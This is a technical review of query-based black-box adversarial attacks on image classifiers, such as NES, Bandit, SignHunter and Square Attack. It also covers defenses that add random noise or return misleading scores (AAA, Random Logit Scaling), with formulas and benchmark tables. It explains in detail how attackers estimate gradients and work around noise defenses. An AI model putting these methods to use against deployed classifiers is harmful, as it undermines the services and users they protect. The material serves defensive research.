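# Randomized outputs and changing models as defenses against query-based attacks on classifiers

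## How attackers estimate gradients from a model's answers

In a query-based attack, the attacker sends inputs to a classifier and compares its answers to find inputs that it misclassifies. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or any knowledge of its internals. Researchers have studied these attacks mainly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, and less often on malware detectors. Some defenses try to make the comparison unreliable by adding random noise to each input, returning misleading scores, or answering successive inputs with different models. Whether these defenses work depends on how the attacker uses the answers.

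### Adversarial examples and the margin loss

The attacker is looking for an adversarial example, an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but receives a wrong label. The attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and searches for a mislabeled image within a fixed distance ε of x. Most of the experiments below measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) and set ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some use the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

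Before it outputs a label, a classifier computes one number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The label is the class with the highest number, and it comes out the same either way. From either kind of score the attacker can compute the margin loss:

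f(x) = score of the correct class − highest score among the other classes

For the cat, the margin loss is 1 in logits and 0.420 in probabilities. The attack succeeds when the margin loss falls below zero, because another class then has the top score. Until then, the margin loss is much more informative than the label. If it falls from 0.42 to 0.40, the label is still "cat", but the attacker can tell that the last change went in the right direction.

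### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's parameters (the white-box setting) can compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Moving each pixel value against the sign of its entry lowers the loss. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, as when a company offers a model over the internet. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks into transfer attacks and query attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the real one. A query attack uses queries, each consisting of one input sent to the real model and the answer it returns. Score-based attacks use the class scores in the answer, and decision-based attacks use only the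 predicted label.

Queries take time and money, so the attacker has a query budget, the maximum number of queries for one input. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reported that one commercial image filter charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 at the time. An attack of a million queries would have cost about $2,400. A budget of 10,000 queries, which has since become customary, would have cost about $18, too little to be much of a deterrent.

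### The finite-difference estimate

Without the parameters the attacker cannot compute the gradient, but can measure slopes. The attacker picks a random direction u (a list of random numbers, one per pixel value), moves the image a small distance μ along it, and compares the two losses:

g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ · u

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector that points along u if the loss rose and against u if it fell. One such vector is a poor estimate of the gradient because it measures the slope in only one direction. The attacker therefore repeats the measurement for many random directions and averages the results. The errors from individual choices of u tend to cancel, and the average approaches the gradient.

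Suppose an image has two pixels, both with the value 0.50, and a margin loss of 0.100. The true gradient near this image is (2, −1), which the attacker does not know. With μ = 0.01 and u = (1, 1), the second query gives a loss of 0.110. The slope is (0.110 − 0.100)/0.01 = 1, so g = (1, 1). With u = (1, −1), the third query gives a loss of 0.130, so the slope is 3 and g = (3, −3). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1), the true gradient. The match is exact only because the two directions are perpendicular and the loss is perfectly linear. The attacker then lowers the first pixel by the full 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05. The loss becomes 0.100 − 0.100 − 0.050 = −0.050, so the attack succeeds with four queries.

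In this example, the attacker's only information about the slope is the differences of 0.010 and 0.030 between answers, and dividing by μ magnifies any error in them. An error of 0.01 in one answer would shift the measured slope by 1. Noise defenses exploit this magnification, which also forces attackers to compromise on step size. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) explains that a smaller step gives a more accurate slope in principle but a less reliable one in practice.

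An input to Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, holds 268,203 values, so measuring the slope for each one separately would take 268,204 queries per gradient. Attackers can use fewer queries by measuring slopes along random directions, because they don't need the whole gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest, and the classifier mislabeled more than 60% of the images. An attack can therefore succeed with an estimate that is wrong for many pixels, so a defense has to do more than make the estimate inaccurate.

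The NES attack, named after natural evolution strategies, applies the estimator almost directly. For each random direction u, the attacker queries the model with the image moved forward and then backward along u, and uses the difference between the two answers. The attacker averages over a batch of directions, shifts every pixel by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimate, clips the image to within ε of the original, and repeats.

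NES computes each gradient estimate from scratch. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of such an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries. The Bandit attack, which Ilyas and colleagues designed to use both patterns, carries a running estimate from step to step, corrects it with two queries at a time, and estimates a single value for each square tile of pixels. With a limit of 10,000 queries against Inception v3, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandit on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandit averaged 703 queries and NES 1,735.

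### Random search

A second family of attacks does not use slopes. In random search, the attacker proposes a change, queries the changed image, and keeps the change if the loss went down, so only the sign of f(x + μu) − f(x) matters. In the two-pixel example, the attacker might first lower both pixels by 0.05. The loss drops from 0.100 to 0.050, so the attacker keeps the change. If the next proposal moves the second pixel to 0.55, the loss drops to −0.050 and the search ends after three queries.

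The standard example is Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which is designed around how image networks process small patches. The ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each color value up or down by the full ε. It then recolors one randomly placed square at a time, also by the full ε, and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss. The squares start at 5% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule. On ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares of uniform color, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were often enough.

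*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which estimates the sign of each entry in the gradient. The attacker starts with a guess for every sign, flips them all, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The attacker then repeats the test on the first half of the entries, the second half, each quarter, and so on in smaller groups. Like NES, SignHunter estimates information about the gradient, but each decision depends only on which of two losses is better, not on the size of the difference.

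To mislead a random search, the defender has to reverse the order of the losses being compared, so that the attacker throws away a good change or keeps a bad one. Errors that preserve the order do no harm to the search. Square Attack is particularly sensitive to reversals because the attacker stores the best loss so far and does not measure it again. If one answer happens to be far too low, the attacker may reject later images that are actually better.

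### Attacks that read only the label

If the service returns no scores, the attacker can't compute the margin loss, and neither family works as described. A decision-based attacker usually starts with a heavily altered image that already gets a wrong label and moves it toward the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Attacks need more queries when the service returns less information. The targeted attacks of Ilyas and colleagues on Inception v3 took a median of 11,550 queries with full scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. Untargeted attacks need fewer queries, and later decision-based methods are much more efficient, but the pattern has held.

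### How strong the attacks are without a defense

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) ran these attacks on undefended models before testing defenses. The tests used 1,000 images each from the standard collections CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: success rate | Average queries | ImageNet, ResNet-50: success rate | Average queries |
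|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 347 | 99.34% | 1,406 |
| Bandit | 100% | 213 | 99.6% | 428 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 213 | 100% | 314 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 115 | 100% | 74 |

The figure of 74 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50 is close to the 73 its inventors found. Without a defense, then, a score-based attack almost always succeeds and uses only about one percent of the queries it is allowed.

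A well-equipped attacker can do even better than these numbers show. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and ranked Square Attack first among the random searches, but the best score-based results overall came from MCG, which combines queries with a substitute model. Evaluations of defenses tend to omit such attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues tested six attacks, none of which uses a substitute model, and *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) used only Square Attack.

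### Where a defender can interfere

A defender can disturb the attacker's comparison at several points between receiving a query and returning an answer. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the input. A defender can also add noise to the network's weights or to its hidden features, the intermediate values between input and output. Other options are to alter only the scores returned to the user, or to keep several models and vary which one answers. Fu and colleagues distinguish changes made before the prediction, which affect the scores indirectly and may alter the label, from changes made after it, which can leave the label intact.

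None of this removes the adversarial examples. For example, if a defense alters scores but never labels, every image that fooled the undefended model still fools the defended one, and an attacker who obtained such an image another way, for instance from a substitute model, can use it at once. The defender hopes to make such images harder to find. Javeri and colleagues aim to increase the number of queries an attack needs, possibly past the attacker's budget. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples, does try to change the classifier's behavior on such images, but Qin and colleagues object that it is costly and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images considerably.

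### How papers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within the budget. The attack failure rate, which Qin and colleagues prefer, is the share for which the attacker does not. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly after the attack. It equals the failure rate if the test includes only images that the model labeled correctly at the start and the defense itself causes no errors. Otherwise the two differ, because a defense that mislabels ordinary images lowers accuracy even without an attack.

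The average number of queries is the most misleading of the usual figures, because most papers compute it over successful attacks only. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, Square Attack averaged 115.19 queries against the undefended ResNet-18 and 114.51 against the same model behind AAA-sine, a defense that alters the returned scores. Yet the defense cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 45.80%. The attack failed on the difficult images, which therefore dropped out of the average. The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. A simpler version of Bandit averaged 1,781 queries and NES averaged 1,735, but the Bandit version failed about half as often and averaged only 1,214 queries on the images where NES succeeded.

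Most of the results above allow 10,000 queries, but Fu and colleagues allow 2,500, and some published figures stop at 1,000. When Dashtbani and colleagues raised the budget from 1,000 to 10,000, the attack's success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4% against a small amount of input noise, but only from 44.0% to 46.2% against AAA-sine. A short budget would therefore make the first defense look stronger but hardly change the result for the second. The limit on the perturbation matters at least as much. Doubling ε to 0.1 cut the average number of queries Square Attack needed on the undefended ResNet-18 from 115 to about 20. Some models are also harder to attack even without a defense. With 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of three undefended ImageNet models to 1.6%, 3.1% and 15.1%, so a defended accuracy of 70% would be a smaller gain on the third model than on the first.

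## The case for adding noise to every query

An attacker usually compares the classifier's outputs for two nearly identical images, and those outputs differ only slightly. An ordinary user mostly wants the label, which depends on a much larger gap between the scores of different classes. Random noise can therefore be large enough to hide the difference the attacker is measuring but too small to change most labels.

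The two-pixel image described earlier has a margin loss of 0.100 and a gradient of (2, −1), whose length is √5, or about 2.24. If the defender adds a fresh random number to each pixel before classifying, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, each answer shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.022. A shift must exceed 0.100 to change the label, which happens about four times in a million queries. But the attacker needs to measure differences of 0.010 and 0.030, and each difference contains the noise of two answers, with a standard deviation of 0.032. Dividing by the step of 0.01 gives a typical error of 3.2 in slopes whose true values are 1 and 3.

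The defender has to add noise to every query because, as Qin and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell which queries come from an attacker.

### Small Noise Defense

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found the same imbalance in a real classifier. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 times each. The margin loss, computed from probabilities, had an average standard deviation of 0.04. Yet noise of this size changed the label of an ordinary image only about 2% of the time, and noise a tenth as large did so only 0.2% of the time. Their Small Noise Defense only adds noise to each input, which takes one line of code and no retraining.

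The noise interferes with both gradient estimation and random search. Because the model classifies each image with noise added, an attacker may accept a new image that appears to lower the loss but actually raises it.

On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on 250 images with an ℓ2 limit of 5 and up to 20,000 queries. The average success rate fell from 87.9% to 29.5% with noise of 0.001 and to 10.0% with noise of 0.01. Three of the six attacks used only the label. Among the score-based attacks, the success rate of SimBA-DCT, a random search over low-frequency patterns, fell from 95.2% to 68.4% with the smaller noise and to 10.4% with the larger. More noise did not always help, since Bandit's success rate fell from 98.4% to 8.4% with the smaller noise but only to 16.4% with the larger.

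With noise of 0.01, SimBA, which tries one small change at a time, stalled near its starting point. Its last queries were an average ℓ2 distance of only 0.57 from the original images, compared with 4.02 without a defense. A misleadingly low early answer, the weakness already noted in Square Attack, could explain this.

Byun and colleagues also found an attack that small noise could not stop. The Subspace Attack takes its search directions from substitute models, so it depends less on the answers to its queries. It succeeded on every image until they combined the noise with adversarial training, which cut its success rate to 42.4%. Many of the remaining successes were on images that the model had misclassified from the start, and the rate without those images was 16.4%.

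Qin and colleagues object that this work overstated the protection from small noise because it did not consider an attacker who responds with larger steps. Their Random Noise Defense adds the same kind of noise to the input, but they ask how large the noise must be relative to the attacker's step.

### How often one comparison goes wrong

The answer for a single comparison follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the loss is linear near the image x. The attacker compares x + μu with x, and the defender adds νv₁ to one image and νv₂ to the other. Here u, v₁ and v₂ are independent lists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, μ is the attacker's step, and ν is the size of the defender's noise. The attacker observes the difference

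μ∇f·u + ν∇f·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the true change in the loss. It is random because u is random, and its standard deviation is μ‖∇f‖, where ‖∇f‖ is the length of the gradient. The second term is noise with a standard deviation of √2·ν‖∇f‖. The attacker gets the wrong sign when the noise has the opposite sign to the true change and is larger in magnitude.

To find how often this happens, plot the true change against the noise, each in units of its own standard deviation. The points form a round cloud, and the wrong signs fill two opposite wedges with an angle of arctan(√2·ν/μ) each. Their share of the full circle is

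P(wrong sign) = (1/π)·arctan(√2·ν/μ)

The length of the gradient cancels, so the error rate is the same whether the loss is steep or flat. For ν = 0.02, the attacker gets the wrong sign in about 49% of comparisons at μ = 0.001, 39% at μ = 0.01 and 16% at μ = 0.05. At 50%, the comparisons would give the attacker no information. The defender therefore wants the noise ν to be much larger than the attacker's step size μ, but an attacker who knows this can raise μ until the steps become too coarse to be useful.

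An error rate well below 50% may not protect the model at all. With ν = μ = 0.01, the formula gives 30%, or about 20% for NES, which compares images 2μ apart. Qin and colleagues found that NES almost never failed at this setting on a CIFAR-10 model. NES pools many comparisons, and the wrong signs occur mostly where the true change is small, so each one has little effect on the attack. A random search that relies on one comparison at a time has less opportunity to correct errors.

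Square Attack doesn't fit the formula neatly because it can move a whole block of pixels from one end of the allowed range to the other, rather than making small random changes to every pixel. When ε = 0.05, that is a change of 0.10, five times the defender's noise at ν = 0.02. This helps explain why input noise weakens Square Attack less than it weakens most attacks.

### What the theorems establish

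Qin and colleagues reached the same ratio by a different route. Their Theorem 1 concerns attacks that estimate the gradient. It assumes that the loss changes by at most L₀ per unit of distance. After Q + 1 steps of a suitable length,

average of ‖∇f_μ,ν‖² ≤ C·(ν/μ + √2/2)/√(Q + 1)

where f_μ,ν is the loss averaged over the random changes that attacker and defender make. The constant C equals 2·L₀^(5/2)·R^(1/2)·d^(3/2)/e^(1/2), where R is the distance limit, d is the number of input values, and e is the error the attacker tolerates from using a nonzero step. A small average gradient means that the attacker has come close to a point where small changes no longer lower the loss.

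To keep the right-hand side constant as the noise grows, the attacker must increase the number of steps in proportion to (ν/μ + √2/2)². With ν = 0.02, the attacker needs about 2.5 times as many steps as without noise at μ = 0.05, 15 times as many at μ = 0.01, and almost 860 times as many at μ = 0.001.

Theorem 3 covers random search. Under the same assumption,

P(wrong sign) ≤ 2·L₀·ν·√d/|f(x + μu) − f(x)|

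The denominator is the true change in the loss, which for small steps is roughly proportional to μ. The bound therefore also grows with ν/μ.

Fu and colleagues object that Qin and colleagues proved upper bounds, but the argument needs lower bounds. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the attacker's error. If noise raises that bound, the attacker is no longer guaranteed fast progress but may still progress quickly. Showing that an attack must be slow would require a proof that the attacker's error stays above some level.

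The objection is correct, as Theorem 3 illustrates. The true change in the loss cannot exceed L₀·μ·‖u‖, and the length of a normal random direction is close to √d, so the bound on the probability is never much below 2ν/μ. Once the noise exceeds half the attacker's step, the bound passes 100% and is useless, yet this is the range in which the defense is supposed to work. The arctangent formula gives the exact probability, but only for a single comparison and a linear loss. The claim that noise slows a whole attack rests on experiments.

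### Input noise against tuned attackers

In the best of the early experiments, Qin and colleagues tuned each attack against the defense, choosing the step size and the number of repeated queries to average (1, 5 or 10) that worked best. They also tested Gaussian augmentation fine-tuning, in which the developer briefly retrains the model on images with random noise. The model can then tolerate more added noise (ν = 0.05 instead of 0.02) with little further loss of clean accuracy. The table shows attack failure rates with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, so higher figures are better for the defender.

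| Attack | No defense | Noise, ν = 0.02 | Fine-tuning + noise, ν = 0.05 | Adversarial training | Adversarial training + noise, ν = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28** | | | | | |
| NES | 1.0% | 5.0% | 51.6% | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Bandit | 3.0% | 47.8% | 84.1% | 62.3% | 89.1% |
| SignHunter | 3.0% | 22.6% | 40.7% | 47.6% | 73.7% |
| Square Attack | 2.0% | 11.6% | 37.8% | 49.9% | 73.0% |
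| **ImageNet, ResNet-50** | | | | | |
| NES | 0.0% | 24.5% | 42.1% | 72.4% | 86.4% |
| Bandit | 2.0% | 53.6% | 60.3% | 41.6% | 81.0% |
| SignHunter | 3.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 15.9% | 38.6% |

Plain noise is a weak defense against the best attack, Square Attack, which still succeeded on 88.4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 89.9% of the ImageNet images. The noise weakened Bandit much more, perhaps because Bandit updates its running estimate using only two queries at a time.

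The fine-tuned models did better, but only part of the improvement came from the noise. Fine-tuning alone, with no noise at query time, raised the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 to 40.7%, most of the way to the 51.6% reached with both. Square Attack's failure rate was only 6.1% with fine-tuning alone, so the noise accounts for most of the improvement against that attack. On ImageNet, fine-tuning and the larger noise together raised Square Attack's failure rate by only 4.5 percentage points over plain noise.

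The strongest result in the table comes from combining noise with adversarial training. Noise raised Square Attack's failure rate by about 23 percentage points on both datasets, which suggests that the two defenses complement each other. An adversarially trained model's scores change less when the image changes slightly, so the attacker needs more successful steps, and noise makes each step less reliable. Square Attack still succeeded against the combined defense on 61.4% of the ImageNet images, and adversarial training had already reduced accuracy on clean images.

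Tuning the attack to the noise changes these figures considerably. Dashtbani and colleagues later tested the same noise level on the same two network designs without tuning the attacks to it. Square Attack failed on 24.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 24.6% of the ImageNet images, more than twice the rates that Qin and colleagues found. The models and images were not identical, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any noise defense tested only against standard attacks.

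### Noise on the scores

A defender can also add noise to the scores instead of the input. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reported that noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.01 stopped attacks allowed a million queries, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Rounding the scores, or adding noise correlated with them, worked less well.

The earlier calculation changes slightly for this kind of noise. If the defender adds independent noise of size σ to every class score, the margin loss contains noise from two classes, and a comparison contains noise from two margin losses. The noise in a comparison then has a standard deviation of 2σ, and

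P(wrong sign) = (1/π)·arctan(2σ/(μ‖∇f‖))

The same amount of output noise hinders the attacker more where the loss is flat than where it is steep. With input noise, a steeper loss increases both the noise and the true change in the loss, so the gradient cancels out of their ratio.

*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds noise to only some answers. If the highest class score exceeds a threshold θ, the user receives the exact scores. Otherwise the defender adds noise of size σ to every score and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Aithal and Li call the scores logits, but they are probabilities. The method relies on the assumption that ordinary images rarely receive low top scores, while an attack must pass through a region of low confidence on its way from one class to another. The defender can therefore add heavy noise in that region with little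 effect on ordinary users.

With θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images rarely succeeded. The success rate of NES fell from 100% to 8%, that of SimBA from 96.5% to 2%, and that of two other score-based attacks from 100% to 0%. The results depended heavily on the threshold, since NES still succeeded on 69% of the images at θ = 0.1.

The results for untargeted attacks were less consistent. At the same threshold of 0.3, Square Attack still succeeded on 38% of the images and SimBA on 96%. Raising the threshold to 0.4 stopped SimBA completely but only lowered Square Attack's success rate to 30%. In these tests, Aithal and Li counted a success only if the change to the image stayed below a limit they set separately for each attack, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the table above.

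A low threshold can leave parts of the boundary between two classes without noise, because the two classes' scores are equal there and each can be as high as 0.5. If an image scores 0.48 for cat and 0.47 for dog, a defender with θ = 0.3 returns exact scores, and an untargeted attacker can cross from cat to dog without receiving a noisy score. Only a threshold of at least 0.5 covers every point on the boundary. A targeted attacker has fewer possible paths, which may be why the defense did better against targeted attacks.

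Aithal and Li also gave attackers larger budgets and different step sizes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, no attack exceeded 12%, even with a nominal budget of ten billion queries. They did not report an attack that averages repeated answers, which is the most obvious response to random noise.

### Noise on hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise inside the network. They choose one or more layers and add fresh random numbers to the values those layers pass on. The probability of a wrong sign has the same form as before, with one extra factor:

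P(wrong sign) = (1/π)·arctan(√2·(ν/μ)·‖∇ₕf‖/‖∇f‖)

Here ∇ₕf is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden features. Nguyen and colleagues use μ and ν for variances, so the ratio appears under a square root in their Theorem 1. The defender benefits from choosing a layer where the loss is sensitive to the features. In their measurements on VGG19, a 19-layer image network, this extra factor also grew as an image moved toward a wrong label, so the noise became more effective as the attack progressed.

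Adding noise to a more sensitive layer is also more likely to change the label by accident, and a defender could get the same disturbance by adding more noise to the input. Adding noise to hidden features is therefore better only if it provides more disturbance for the same loss of clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the best layer is one where gradients are large for images with a wide margin and small for images with a narrow one. On VGG19, the deeper layers came closer to this than the input did.

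They tested the claim by adjusting both kinds of noise so that each reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. On CIFAR-10, with a loss of about two percentage points, VGG19 kept 58.4% accuracy after 10,000 queries of Square Attack with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise. The difference was much smaller on the other networks. ResNet-50 kept 52.8% with feature noise and 48.8% with input noise, and DeiT, a transformer, kept 67.9% and 67.6%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was about two to four points higher with feature noise on all four networks. At the same clean accuracy, feature noise is thus usually slightly better, but its advantage was large only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

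The gradient is also only a partial guide to the best layer for adding noise. When the same amount of noise was added to one layer at a time, accuracy under Square Attack rose steadily with the gradient across the four layers tested in ViT, another transformer. In VGG19, however, adding noise to the layer with the second-largest gradient gave the lowest accuracy of the four, 50.6%.

Like input noise, feature noise combined well with adversarial training. The accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network attacked with 1,000 queries of Square Attack was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with feature noise alone and 77.8% with both.

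Nguyen and colleagues also define a successful attack with unusual care. A randomized model may label the same image correctly on one query and wrongly on the next, so they count an image as adversarial only if the model's average output gives it a wrong label. This stricter rule suits an attacker who needs an image that works reliably. An attacker who only has to get one picture past a filter may need just one wrong answer, and noise near the decision boundary can help produce it.

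### Later tests of the four designs

Dashtbani and colleagues compared noise on the input, logits and features under the same conditions, and added their own defense, Random Logit Scaling. It multiplies all the logits by one positive random number, drawn again for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the label doesn't change, but the margin loss does. With the logits of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the margin loss in probabilities is 0.420. Multiplying the logits by 0.5 lowers it to 0.199, and multiplying them by 2 raises it to 0.750.

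The next table gives attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. Each cell gives the rate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 first and ResNet-50 on ImageNet second, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | Logit noise, σ = 1 | Feature noise | Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 88.42% / 83.75% | 87.41% / 78.42% | 84.90% / 79.63% | 79.36% / 57.82% |
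| Bandit | 54.92% / 53.34% | 51.10% / 82.29% | 57.48% / 67.53% | 25.73% / 54.21% |
| SignHunter | 60.27% / 52.18% | 43.12% / 76.45% | 45.12% / 57.97% | 18.83% / 24.47% |
| Square Attack | 79.02% / 75.45% | 66.19% / 87.78% | 70.94% / 77.52% | 59.85% / 59.55% |

None of the three older designs stops Square Attack on more than about a third of the images. Logit noise is the best of them against Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and the worst on ImageNet, so a defender cannot choose among them from results on one dataset. Dashtbani and colleagues label the logit noise "Boundary Defense" but describe it only as noise added to the logits. Aithal and Li add noise to probabilities, and only when confidence is below a threshold, so these results are weak evidence about their rule.

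Fu and colleagues ran a shorter test on ImageNet, with 2,500 queries of standard Square Attack. Noise of ν = 0.02 raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under attack from 1.6% to 53.3%, and that of MaxViT-T, a more robust network, from 15.1% to 73.0%. Doubling the noise from 0.01 to 0.02 contributed only 6.9 points of the gain for the WideResNet-50 and 1.7 points for MaxViT-T.

Javeri and colleagues found that input noise did not help against BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. With 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 79.78% of CIFAR-10 images without a defense and 82.9% with noise of ν = 0.01. This is consistent with the ratio ν/μ, because the noise is tiny compared with the attacker's changes. Random Logit Scaling, which disturbs the scores however much the attacker changes the pixels, reduced the success rate to 51.77%.

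## The case for returning misleading scores

Noise hides the change in the loss that the attacker is trying to measure. A defender can instead return scores that make the loss appear to change in the wrong direction. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argues that a defender may as well alter the scores directly, because the attacker sees any change to the input, model or output only through its effect on the returned scores.

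A defender can alter scores after the prediction to raise or lower the margin loss, and clean accuracy is unaffected as long as the same class stays on top. Input noise, in contrast, always changes a few labels. False scores can also withstand repeated queries better than noise. Random errors tend to cancel when an attacker repeats a query and averages the answers, but a false score computed from the input by a fixed rule is the same every time, so averaging doesn't correct it.

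Defenders had already used misleading scores against model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on the model's answers. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) proposed an extra output layer that changes the class probabilities to make the copy worse while preserving the original's accuracy. A query attack uses the scores to search for images closer to a wrong label, so to mislead it, the defender must make the false scores depend on how close each image is to that label.

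### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Chen and colleagues' defense, AAA, makes the loss appear to rise when it is falling. Reversing the loss everywhere would ruin the scores for ordinary users, because the clearest images would get the least confident scores. AAA therefore divides the possible losses into intervals of length τ and reverses the loss only within each interval, so the reported value stays within about τ of the true one.

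The defender doesn't know the correct label, so AAA treats the model's top class as correct and computes the margin loss l from the two highest logits. It then finds the center c of the interval that contains l:

c = (⌊l/τ⌋ + 1/2)·τ

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With τ = 6, the value Chen and colleagues used, every loss between 0 and 6 has the center 3, and every loss between 6 and 12 has the center 9. The defender then calculates a false loss l′ using one of two curves:

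AAA-linear: l′ = c − α·(l − c)

AAA-sine: l′ = l − α·τ·sin(π·(1 − 2(l − c)/τ))

The number α sets the strength of the distortion. Chen and colleagues used α = 1 for the linear curve and α = 0.7 for the sine curve, which gives the following values.

| True margin loss | Reported by AAA-linear | Reported by AAA-sine |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.64 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.36 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
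| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.64 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.64 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.54 |

Suppose a random search against AAA-linear starts from an image with a true loss of 7 and a reported loss of 11. A change that lowers the true loss to 5 lowers the reported loss to 1, so the attacker keeps it. The next change lowers the true loss to 4 but raises the reported loss to 2, so the attacker discards it. A change that raises the true loss to 5.5 lowers the reported loss to 0.5, so the attacker keeps it. The search drifts back toward a true loss of 6 and can succeed only if a single change lowers the true loss from there to below zero.

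AAA-sine reverses the loss in the middle of each interval, but near the ends the reported and true losses move in the same direction. For example, as the true loss falls from about 4.3 to 1.7, the reported loss rises from 0.2 to 5.8. Chen and colleagues added this version because the conspicuous jump between intervals in AAA-linear might prompt an attacker to reverse the search.

Next, the defender needs logits that produce the false loss. AAA searches for a set of logits z that minimizes

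|margin loss of z − l′| + β·|confidence of z − p′|

where the confidence is the highest probability after softmax. The target p′ is a corrected confidence, which AAA obtains by dividing the original logits by a constant chosen to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy. Chen and colleagues set β = 5 and ran 100 steps of a standard optimizer for each answer. The search involves only one number per class, so it is fast.

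AAA's targets for loss and confidence can conflict. In a ten-class problem, a margin loss of 5 in logits means the top probability is at least 94%, so AAA cannot report both that loss and a confidence of 70%. In an attack that Chen and colleagues plotted, the correction lowered the reported loss below its target, but the reported loss still mostly moved in the opposite direction to the true loss.

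The tests of AAA-linear allowed 2,500 queries per image. The distance limits were 8/255 (0.031) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (0.016) for ImageNet, both smaller than the usual 0.05. The table gives accuracy under attack, first for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 and then for a WideResNet-50 on ImageNet. Higher accuracy is better for the defender.

| Attack | No defense | Input noise | Adversarial training | AAA-linear |
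|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.78% / 77.11% | 91.05% / 75.32% | 87.02% / 66.30% | 94.84% / 77.17% |
| NES | 12.24% / 64.93% | 68.19% / 66.05% | 81.01% / 64.38% | 85.95% / 67.06% |
| Bandit | 41.03% / 65.77% | 41.65% / 61.38% | 76.25% / 63.98% | 78.36% / 70.53% |
| SimBA | 3.95% / 20.90% | 64.34% / 63.27% | 75.85% / 47.60% | 83.36% / 67.14% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% / 13.88% | 47.82% / 52.98% | 66.79% / 56.22% | 76.71% / 56.80% |
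| Square Attack | 0.09% / 9.25% | 49.15% / 50.54% | 67.44% / 51.11% | 80.59% / 62.51% |

AAA-linear gave the highest accuracy in every row with an attack and, unlike the other two defenses, did not lower clean accuracy. The ImageNet results for NES and Bandit are poor evidence, because these attacks had little effect at such a small limit even without a defense. Against Square Attack, AAA-linear was 11 to 13 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training.

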